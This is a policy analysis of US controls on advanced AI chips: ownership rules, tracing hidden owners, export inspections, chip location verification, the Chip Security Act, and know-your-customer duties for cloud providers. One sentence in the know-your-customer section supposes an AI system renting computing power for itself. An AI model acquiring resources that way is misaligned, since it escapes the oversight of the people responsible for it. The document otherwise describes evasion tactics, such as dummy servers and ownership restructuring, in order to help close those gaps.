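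The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that China suspended its new export controls on rare earths in exchange. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the rule's suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, the Entity List does not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiary unless BIS names it too, although a November 2026 rule on rented chips does take into account where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

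Six weeks is too short to show whether the rule worked. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) estimates that the rule covered thousands of additional companies, potentially tens of thousands. Yet in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected a year's suspension to save only 245 licence applications. If both figures are about right, BIS must have assumed that most of these companies buy little from exporters or that exporters would drop them instead of applying.

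### A worked example

Suppose a listed firm, L, owns 40 percent of company A, which wants to buy servers. L also owns 60 percent of company B, and B owns 15 percent of A. All three are foreign.

Because L owns more than half of B, the Affiliates Rule treats B like a listed party and counts B's whole 15 percent stake in A. Added to L's own 40 percent, that makes 55 percent, so the rule applies to A. L's economic share of A, its claim on A's profits, is only 49 percent (40 percent plus 60 percent of 15 percent).

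Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) compares this method to a light switch, because a company in the chain counts either fully or not at all. L could exploit this by selling 11 percent of B to a friendly investor. L would then own 49 percent of B, so B's stake in A would no longer count. L's total would drop from 55 to 40 percent and the rule would no longer cover A, although L's economic share would fall by less than two points, to about 47 percent. Davis Polk describes a more extreme case in which a listed firm has nearly 70 percent of the economic interest in a company and the Treasury's version of the rule still does not cover that company. The law firm thinks BIS would probably count ownership the same way.

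Now suppose a person, P, owns 45 percent of L. Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives P 45 percent of 49 percent, or about 22 percent, of A.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Affiliates Rule catch A? | 40% + 15% | Yes, at 55% |
| What is L's economic share of A? | 40% + (60% × 15%) | 49% |
| Does the rule catch A if L cuts its stake in B to 49%? | 40% | No |
| Does P meet a 25% ownership test for A? | 45% × 49% | No, at about 22% |

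A register that multiplies stakes in this way, as the new EU regulation generally does, would not list P on ownership alone. It should list P if P controls L, perhaps because L's other shareholders are scattered and rarely vote together. P could then direct both L's 40 percent and B's 15 percent. Under British law, by contrast, an indirect stake counts only if the person has a majority stake in the company in between. If P had 45 percent of L, P would count as holding none of A, but with 51 percent of L, P would count as holding the full 55 percent of A.

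An exporter may not see the whole ownership chain. If it finds L's 40 percent stake but cannot discover who owns B, it has to resolve the question or ask for a licence, so secrecy counts against the buyer. This is the best feature of the Affiliates Rule, but it helps much less if L holds its stake through a nominee, because the exporter then sees no listed party and has no particular reason to ask.

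### When the register is empty

Suppose Birch is a new Delaware company whose filings name only an employee of the agent that formed it. An investigator then has to rely on records made for reasons other than disclosing ownership. The most useful ones usually come from someone with money at stake, such as a lender who wants to know who will repay the loan.

1. Collect every filing Birch has made, including superseded ones. First directors, old names and early share transfers often stay on file after a company has tidied its current entry, as Megaspeed's old name did.
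2. Look for Birch abroad. A foreign branch may have had to give its registrar more than Delaware asked for. It also helps to search from the top down, because companies on a stock exchange usually list their main subsidiaries in annual reports.
3. Search for the directors in other countries' registers. Someone who sits on four boards is a good lead. Someone who sits on 2,000 is a professional nominee and leads only to the agent.
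4. Treat addresses with the same caution. BIS does this itself: the Affiliates Rule doesn't reach a company merely because its unlisted owner operates from an address on the Entity List, since that address may belong to a firm that provides secretarial services to many clients.
5. Read the accounts and note who audited them, if Birch publishes any. International accounting standards require a company to name its parent and its ultimate controlling party. A company without revenue also has to satisfy its auditor that it can pay its bills, and the note explaining this often names the backer.
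6. Find the lenders. An American lender that takes servers as security will normally file a public notice naming the borrower and describing the equipment. Britain has a similar register of charges. The loan agreement itself may contain a guarantee from the parent.
7. Search procurement records, as WireScreen's researcher did for Chinese buyers, and court records. In a US federal civil case, a company must disclose any parent corporation and any publicly held corporation that owns 10 percent or more of its stock, which is well below the usual register threshold. Lawsuits between business partners can be better still, because one side may produce the secret agreement.

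The investigator should then check how many of these clues are independent. A shared director and a shared address amount to one weak link if the same agent supplied both. A loan guarantee from Alder and an accounting note that names Alder are much stronger evidence, because a bank and an auditor each had a reason to get the name right. The investigator should also check dates, since a company that owned Birch in 2024 may have sold it before the training run began.

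Even a good trace may stop at a company or trust, with no available document identifying a person behind it. Investigators can still report their findings, as long as they distinguish proven owners from likely controllers and from companies with looser connections.

Tracing owners is slow. A chain of ownership through three countries may require an official request to each government, and the reply may contain little information, as Singapore says it did in the Megaspeed case. A 100-day training run could easily end before the second government replied.

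### Is a register worth the intrusion?

The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) argues that data from an ownership register help police and prosecutors catch money launderers and fraudsters. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American duty to report ownership a burden on millions of law-abiding owners.

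FinCEN estimated in 2022 that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report. Across 32 million companies, that comes to at least $2.7 billion, and hardly any of those companies could have anything to do with frontier AI. The register would have been far too expensive if its only use were finding hidden AI developers, so it could be justified only by its use against ordinary crime.

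Privacy is a serious objection to a public register, which can show a stalker or a kidnapper who owns what. It is a weaker objection to a closed database like FinCEN's, though some critics object to the collection itself. The Buckeye Institute's *Amicus Brief in Texas Top Cop Shop v Blanche* (2026) argues that the Corporate Transparency Act treats every incorporation as permission for the federal government to gather personal information in bulk. Trade associations raised similar concerns in the *Main Street Joint Trades Letter* (2026). But a federal appeals court held in December 2025 that the act does not violate the Fourth Amendment on its face, and Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges.

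A narrower duty would suit AI better. A government could require ownership details only from companies that buy or rent more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. That would probably mean thousands of filers at most, few enough for officials to check each one, and the filings could stay confidential. The threshold for naming an owner could be 5 percent, as it is for privately held AI developers in New York. The rule would have covered Megaspeed but not Janford, whose 400 A100s fell below the chip threshold. A buyer could still split its orders among several shells, so sellers would have to add up orders from companies with the same directors or the same source of money.

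The Affiliates Rule puts the burden on exporters instead. Gibson Dunn points out that small exporters who used to check names against a free government list would have to pay for ownership data or do the research themselves. Paying may not be enough, because no screening tool has complete data, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) warns. It seems unfair to hold an exporter strictly liable for a fact that nobody could have found. BIS has intelligence that exporters lack, and has said it may issue guidance on particular companies the rule covers. If the rule returns in January, BIS should do this routinely, so that thousands of exporters don't each have to trace the same owner.

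## Checking who ends up with the chips

A buyer with a clean ownership record can still pass its chips to someone else. Exporters and BIS therefore try to find out who will use the chips and where. Their checks start with the order and can continue long after delivery. Suppose Elm, an invented cloud company in Dubai, orders 500 servers with eight H100s each from an American supplier. The United States requires a licence to send such chips to the Emirates, so this order can go through every check.

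### From the order to the licence

The supplier checks Elm, its directors and its shipping agents against the government's lists. It then looks for red flags, which are facts that make the buyer's story doubtful. In guidance from May 2025, BIS suggests checking when a new customer was founded, and taking extra care with companies formed after the chip controls of October 2022. It also suggests asking where the customer's parent is based and whether the data centre can run the chips.

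The supplier can calculate how much power Elm's data centre would need. At the H100 figure used earlier, 4,000 chips need about 5.8 megawatts, or 6.4 to 9.9 megawatts with cooling and other losses. A company with that much capacity should be able to produce a lease or an electricity contract. If Elm can't, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Not asking doesn't protect the supplier, because US export rules treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But the supplier has a reason to be easily satisfied, since the order is worth $120 million to $200 million at the prices quoted earlier.

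Elm then signs an end-user statement, in which it gives the chips' site and purpose and promises not to pass them on without permission. A dishonest buyer can sign it anyway, but prosecutors then have a specific lie to charge. For Chinese buyers of licensed computers, China's commerce ministry issues the statement.

The licence application names the purchaser, the intermediaries and the end user. BIS shares it with the Defense, State and Energy departments, whose officials may have intelligence that the supplier lacks. The departments can ask for conditions, such as a ban on resale. None of these steps requires anyone to have seen Elm's building.

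### What an inspector can see

In a pre-licence check, a US official visits the buyer before BIS decides whether to grant the licence. The official can see whether Elm has staff, whether the site has power and cooling, and whether the managers can explain why they want 4,000 chips. This works well against a front that has spent little on its cover, but one with a real data centre will pass. The official also can't inspect the chips, which haven't shipped yet.

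After delivery, BIS can make a second visit, called a post-shipment verification, to count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the shipping papers. Labels are easy to fake, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly faked them, so a more careful inspector would switch the servers on and test the chips electronically. Each of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips holds a unique secret key that it can use to answer a random challenge, which a dummy server could not do because it has no such key.

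The inspector doesn't need to test every machine. If 50 of Elm's 500 servers are dummies and the inspector tests 30 at random, the chance of picking at least one dummy is about 96 percent. With only five dummies it falls to about 27 percent, but five servers hold 40 chips, too few to matter much to a frontier training run. These odds hold only if the inspector chooses the servers, because a host who chooses them can avoid the dummies.

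| What the inspector finds | What it establishes | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with the right serial numbers | Machines with those labels were there that day | Dummies, or genuine servers without their chips |
| Chips that answer with their own keys | The genuine chips were there that day | A move the following week |
| Heavy power use and network traffic | Somebody is using the machines | A customer who logs in from another country |
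| A lease, staff and electricity bills | The site is a working data centre | Whoever paid for it |

A company with two sites might also move one set of servers between them ahead of the inspectors. Inspectors would expose this by visiting both sites on the same day or by recording the chips' keys at each.

### When a check fails

If Elm fails the first visit, BIS can refuse the licence. If it fails the second, BIS can begin an investigation and order the supplier to stop shipping. When BIS cannot confirm that a foreign company is what it claims to be, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which is less harsh than the Entity List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions to supply the company, and they need a signed statement from it even for goods that require no licence.

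Sometimes a buyer can't be checked because its government won't allow a visit. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS gives that government 60 days and then starts adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a visit, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List. The two periods total 120 days, which is longer than the 100-day training run estimated earlier. Both lists restrict future purchases but leave the company with the chips it already has.

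### How much checking can BIS do?

BIS completed more than 1,500 end-use checks in the 2023 fiscal year, a record at the time. In the mid-2020s it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region where Megaspeed operated. Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million. The agency also says it hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. That should help, though much of the checking of foreign buyers has to happen abroad.

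These checks cover every kind of controlled product, and BIS makes about one for every 25 of the roughly 40,000 licence applications it handles each year. Large AI clusters would be much easier to cover. If there were about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, BIS could have visited all of them with a third of that year's checks. For the largest clusters, getting permission to enter and knowing what to test are therefore more serious limits than the number of visits.

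The share of checks that fail is a poor measure of how common diversion is. BIS chooses many of its targets because it already doubts them, so the failure rate should be higher than it would be across all buyers. The rate also leaves out any front that BIS didn't visit because it looked respectable.

In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used*. It found that the Commerce Department had completed post-shipment visits for 428 of the 7,680 licences it approved for countries of concern over three years, or about 6 percent. Officials frequently did not check whether the buyer was obeying the licence conditions. They often lacked the technical training to judge, and some buyers did not know what the conditions were. BIS has changed a good deal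 since then, but an AI cluster is harder to assess than most of what those officials inspected.

The auditors singled out China for limiting access. Later in 2004 the two governments agreed on terms for visits. China's commerce ministry arranges the visits and sends its own officials along, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare. The same ministry vouches for buyers in writing and controls access to their buildings. China's cooperation has varied. BIS took some Chinese companies off the Unverified List in December 2022 after China let it complete the checks.

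### New Matrix and the empty office

In 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to make many more judgements about Chinese companies. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in China. The following month, BIS promised case-by-case review of the H200 and similar chips in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). One company it approved was New Matrix, which was to build H200s into AI servers.

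New York Times reporters visited New Matrix's listed address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, and found an empty grey shell with wires hanging where the lights should have been (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of their article). The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it. The reporters found little evidence that New Matrix, which was 17 months old, really existed in China.

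Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), an English summary of the investigation, reports that two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road and its founder, Li Bin. Wise Road is a Chinese private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the reporters that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond.

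The Times had found something similar in September. Maginfra, another approved company, had an office that appeared unused, and analysts linked the company to Inspur, the blacklisted server maker. Some other approved companies had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers.

A BIS spokesman replied that the agency carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and pointed to its new officers and $324 million in penalties in 2025. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said it made no sense for China's military to depend on American technology and that China had strictly limited H200 imports. Neither spokesman explained who runs New Matrix. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* quotes Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, who doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing the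 necessary due diligence.

An empty registered office is weak evidence by itself, because a company can register in one place and work in another. But New Matrix's job was to assemble servers, which requires a workshop. BIS could settle much of the matter by naming the workshop and having someone count what is in it. The ownership link is also unproven, since it consists of people who appear in two sets of records. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, which would in any case have applied only if listed parties owned at least half of New Matrix.

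The approval is still hard to explain. A supplier following BIS's guidance would have been more cautious after seeing the founding date, and after one visit to the address it would have asked the question that reporters raised months later.

### What happened to the approved H200s?

New Matrix was one of roughly two dozen Chinese firms cleared to buy or handle H200s, according to people who spoke to the Times. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS's figures on chip export approvals on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia and AMD chips. BIS approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had applied to sell.

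The names in these records need the same care as those in any company register, because one group can appear under more than one name. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent Technology and 75,000 AMD chips for Oriental Power Holdings, which Tencent wholly owns. ByteDance also appears under two names, with 75,000 chips approved for each. The companies weren't necessarily hiding anything, but a reader who did not know the subsidiaries would count only half the chips approved for each group.

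BIS marked the licences "Approved, not shipped" in tables dated 11 May 2026, so the figure of 879,000 is not a count of chips in China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that some were delivered to ByteDance and Tencent that August, but that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them. About 600,000 H200s were sitting there by early November, according to a Reuters report cited by Times of AI. At the H100's power figure, they would need about 870 megawatts, excluding cooling. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on 17 November it would stop selling H200s in China.

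An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong could fill about 20 clusters of the size estimated earlier. The licence conditions do not make these chips easy to track. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) lists independent laboratory testing in the United States among the requirements. Testing establishes what a chip can do, and shipping the chips through the United States creates records, but neither helps much once a chip has reached its buyer.

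### Asking a chip where it is

A chip that can report its own position would save inspectors many trips. Satellite positioning works badly inside a data centre and is fairly easy to fake, so most proposals rely instead on how long the chip takes to answer a message.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signature but cannot produce it.
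2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered and that nobody recorded the answer in advance.
5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.
6. Other servers repeat the test, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

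Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal takes 20 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, it spends at most 10 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 200 × 10 = 2,000 kilometres away. The chip is probably much closer, because cables bend and equipment adds delay. Both can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

Suppose the server is in Dubai, near Elm. The nearest part of China is more than 2,200 kilometres away, so an answer within 20 milliseconds suggests that the chip is not in China. But a cheat could use radio links or hollow fibre, which carry signals at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, and an answer could then come from up to 3,000 kilometres away in the same time. A cautious verifier would therefore ask for a faster answer. Iran is harder to rule out because its coast is only about 150 kilometres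 from Dubai, so the answer would have to arrive within about a millisecond.

A slow answer may mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. No answer could mean smuggling, a broken cable or a server in storage. The test works well for confirming that a chip is where it should be, but someone still has to investigate the chips that fail it.

The weak point is the key, because if a smuggler could copy it out of the chip, an ordinary computer in Dubai could answer while the chip worked in China. Relaying the messages to China without copying the key would not help the smuggler, since the relay adds delay.

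### Tests, and Nvidia's change of mind

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, says that working prototypes already run on H100s. In the same appeal, it quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". A prototype shows that a chip can respond to a location check, but not how often chips at their declared locations would fail the check across thousands of data centres with firewalls and poor connections.

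Nvidia now has a larger trial of its own. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, software that uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorised sites. It covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

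Voltgrid News also cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait or Hong Kong from Shenzhen, let alone two warehouses in the same city.

Nvidia had been much less helpful in 2025, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of chip smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker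 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. His account is still easy to believe, because two weeks after the interview Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use the technology.

Feasibility is therefore no longer a persuasive objection to country-level checks, though their reliability remains an open question. Security is a more serious concern. Reporting software inside a data centre gives attackers a new target, and customers may fear that a chip that reports its location could also be shut down remotely. Foster's original plan, which Reuters described before he introduced a bill, would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. A later draft dropped the idea. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*,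 that draft avoids mandatory kill switches and bars features that could weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

Some military and commercial data centres have no outside connection, so their chips cannot respond to a remote server. Inspectors would have to go there in person.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make these checks a legal duty. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced their version on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It had not become law by 4 December 2026, but it was close. Congressional leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).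 Congress had not yet released the final text. At a hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic on-site audits would count as such a mechanism, so the department could satisfy the law without requiring electronic location checks. Exporters would also have to report any chips whose location they could not confirm and any signs of tampering.

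Rehman's main complaint is that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, because a company that knows the date can borrow servers for the day. The bill would still allow the Commerce Department to make surprise visits, so whether it does will depend largely on the rules the department writes. Rehman also criticises the timetable, which allowed 180 days in the original bill. If Congress passes the newer version in December 2026, the first requirement might not take effect until December 2027.

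The most useful provision for an investigator of hidden AI projects may be an optional one that would let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. This record would supply much of the independent list of machines that the disclosure laws lack. The department would still need a way to check the end users, because location tests confirm only where a chip is.

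### The right place and the wrong user

A location check cannot identify a chip's owner. If Elm's shareholders sell the company to a front, the chips stay in Dubai and still respond to location checks from the same racks with the same keys. Only a new check on Elm's ownership would reveal the sale.

A location test can't identify who is using a chip. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found that Megaspeed had sent chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. All of those chips could have passed a location test. An on-site inspector would have seen genuine servers running at a declared address, and would have needed the operator's customer records to learn who was using them.

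## Identifying who rents computing power

A developer can rent chips without its name appearing on the purchase order, the export licence or the building's lease. Only the rental contract, the payments and the logins connect it to the machines, and the cloud provider has records of all three.

For years, US export law treated renting advanced chips much more leniently than buying them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. A Chinese company that could not import H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates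 that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

Renting computing power can be close to owning it. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, according to Grunewald. A customer that finances the machines, uses them and holds the provider's business as security has much of what an owner has, even if it isn't the registered owner. The provider can also be an unlikely company. Chinese financing filings describe Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, as renting banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

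### Know your customer, from banks to clouds

Banks must identify their customers before opening accounts for them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out how the United States could put the same duty on companies that rent out AI chips. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. At the time, American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before providing access to advanced AI computing.

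The scheme would apply from a threshold total number of operations. Providers could work out the number of operations from the chip-hours they bill. The government would revise the threshold regularly as training methods improved.

Above the threshold, the provider would verify the customer's identity. For a company, this has to include identifying its owners, as banks do, because a front can produce a genuine certificate of incorporation. The provider would also keep records, look for fraud and report any customer that matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. The government could then tell the provider to refuse service. Egan and Heim add that such checks could stop an AI system from renting machines for itself.

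They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. Exported chips cannot be recalled, whereas a provider can see how much computing a tenant uses and cut it off at any moment. A ban might also take business from American companies while Chinese developers built up their own supply. This is a good argument for watching customers closely, but cutting off a tenant does little once it has finished training and downloaded the model.

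The Commerce Department took up part of the idea in January 2024. It proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had finalized neither requirement when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 a year later, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks were based on an older order and could have survived, but they appear never to have taken effect.

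Another attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have closed the rental gap for Chinese companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework*, but BIS never enforced it. In May 2025, BIS instead issued guidance asking chip sellers to check cloud companies more closely when they noticed red flags, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster*. Sellers can't easily do this, because a cloud company may not find its customers until long after the sale. The January 2026 policy on H200 exports to China goes further, requiring applicants to list any remote users who are based in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran (Federal Register, 2026).

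### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule controls the supply of chips, which BIS has always regulated, rather than remote access to them. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to certain foreign companies, whether directly or through someone else.

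The companies in question are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Venezuela. A subsidiary elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that appears in Megaspeed's records, would clearly count. BIS will decide applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's machines between two of its buildings. The limit also applies across "linked data centres", sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system.

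A licence can become necessary long after the chips arrive. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the limit next year, its owner or operator must apply, even if neither took part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A customer with 29,000 H100s could nearly finish the 10^26 FLOP run in those 90 days.

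The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in the listed countries. This check is broader than the licence test. For example, it should reveal a Chinese investor who owns a tenth of a customer's shares, but that stake does not mean the customer needs a licence if the customer and its ultimate parent are both headquartered outside the listed countries.

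Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt because BIS does not consider them the same threat. But they can run on the same chips as a language model, so if a customer with several thousand chips says it is running a recommender system, the provider ought to check what the chips are doing. This requires the technical signals discussed in the next section.

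Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly. The reports could become a useful record of who has chips in the region, though a front with an American address and a hidden parent would try to use the exemption. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and other penalties.

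### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For the H100 this gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* supports this figure. It equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which works out to about 15,800 per chip.

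- Chips at the limit: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.
- Useful work in a day at 40 percent utilisation: 760 × 3.42 × 10^19 ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.
- Time for 10^26 FLOP: 10^26 ÷ (2.6 × 10^22) ≈ 3,850 days, or about ten and a half years.

A Chinese company that stays just below the limit at one data centre therefore can't train a frontier model there in a useful amount of time. It would need about 39 such data centres to finish in 100 days. The limit is also low enough to catch much smaller projects, since 760 H100s need only about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU's duties begin. Only about 300 of the newer GB200 chips, which fill just over four standard racks, are needed to reach the limit. If Apex's deposits were for 76,000 Blackwell chips, as estimated earlier, that agreement alone was for about 250 times the limit.

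The limit measures capacity regardless of how long the customer rents it, unlike the threshold that Egan and Heim proposed. A company that rents 5,000 H100s for a single day exceeds the limit, even though it can do less than 0.2 percent of the work in a 10^26-operation run in that time. A company that rents 700 chips can keep them for a decade without exceeding it. However, capacity has a practical advantage because the provider knows it before signing the contract, but learns the total number of operations only as the customer performs them.

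### Hazel wants 4,000 chips

Suppose Elm, the invented cloud company in Dubai, has received its export licence and its 4,000 H100s. Hazel, an invented company in Singapore, asks to rent all of them for two years, which is long enough to perform 10^26 FLOP. At the rental prices quoted earlier, Hazel would pay $105 million to $175 million, not much less than Elm paid for the chips, so Elm has a strong incentive to accept.

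Hazel's only director is a nominee supplied by the firm that set it up. Its money comes from a loan from Juniper, an invented technology company in China. The chips total 63 million TPP, more than five times the limit, so Elm needs to know whether the rule covers Hazel.

| Elm's check | What it would reveal | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's company register | Hazel's age, its director and shareholder, and that the director is a nominee | Whom the director acts for |
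| The director's passport | That the director exists | Who gives the director instructions |
| A signed statement of beneficial owners | A name, and someone to prosecute if it is false | The real owner, if the statement is false |
| A visit to Hazel's office | Whether Hazel has engineers who could train a model | Engineers who work for someone else |
| Bank statements and loan agreements | Juniper's money, and any rights it has over Hazel | Juniper, if it lends through another company |
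| Login records, once the service starts | The places from which people connect | Users who connect through a computer in Singapore |

The passport check is the cheapest and gives Elm the least information. The loan agreement is the most valuable document because Juniper will want its rights in writing. If the agreement lets Juniper appoint Hazel's directors or take over Hazel's shares, Elm has good reason to doubt that Hazel is independent. An office visit would also help. Grunewald recounts that New York Times reporters who went to Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of the company's directors were based in China.

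Suppose Elm does find the loan. Whether it needs a licence depends on what Juniper gets in return. If Juniper secretly owns Hazel, Hazel's ultimate parent is in China and Elm needs a licence. If Juniper is only a lender and Hazel is training a model for itself, Elm probably doesn't need one, because a loan alone does not make Juniper a parent. But if Hazel is training the model for Juniper, Elm is supplying Juniper indirectly, and the rule applies no matter who owns Hazel. Elm should ask who will receive the finished model, which most ownership forms leave out.

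If Juniper's headquarters were in Canada, Elm would need no licence under the remote-access rule, and Hazel could hide its funder without anyone breaking that rule. The rule is meant to keep computing power from particular countries, so an investigator looking for a concealed developer from anywhere else would still need something like the broader scheme that Egan and Heim proposed.

### What Elm has to know

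Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) notes that most US export controls, including the suspended Affiliates Rule, impose strict liability. The remote-access control, however, applies only to someone with "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which includes deliberate ignorance and awareness that such use is highly probable.

If a provider checks a customer carefully and the customer deceives it with good forgeries, the provider probably hasn't broken the rule. This is fair to the provider, but it also means that a developer that can afford a convincing front can get its chips without the provider being at fault.

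It is unclear how much suspicious evidence amounts to a high probability. A nominee director alone surely isn't enough, since many lawful companies have one, but a nominee director together with a Chinese lender, no engineers and an order for 4,000 chips probably is. In cases between these, two honest providers could decide differently, and Hazel can keep asking providers until one accepts, as the buyer of a shell company can. Providers could reduce this risk by reporting the large customers they turn away, so that the next provider knows to ask why.

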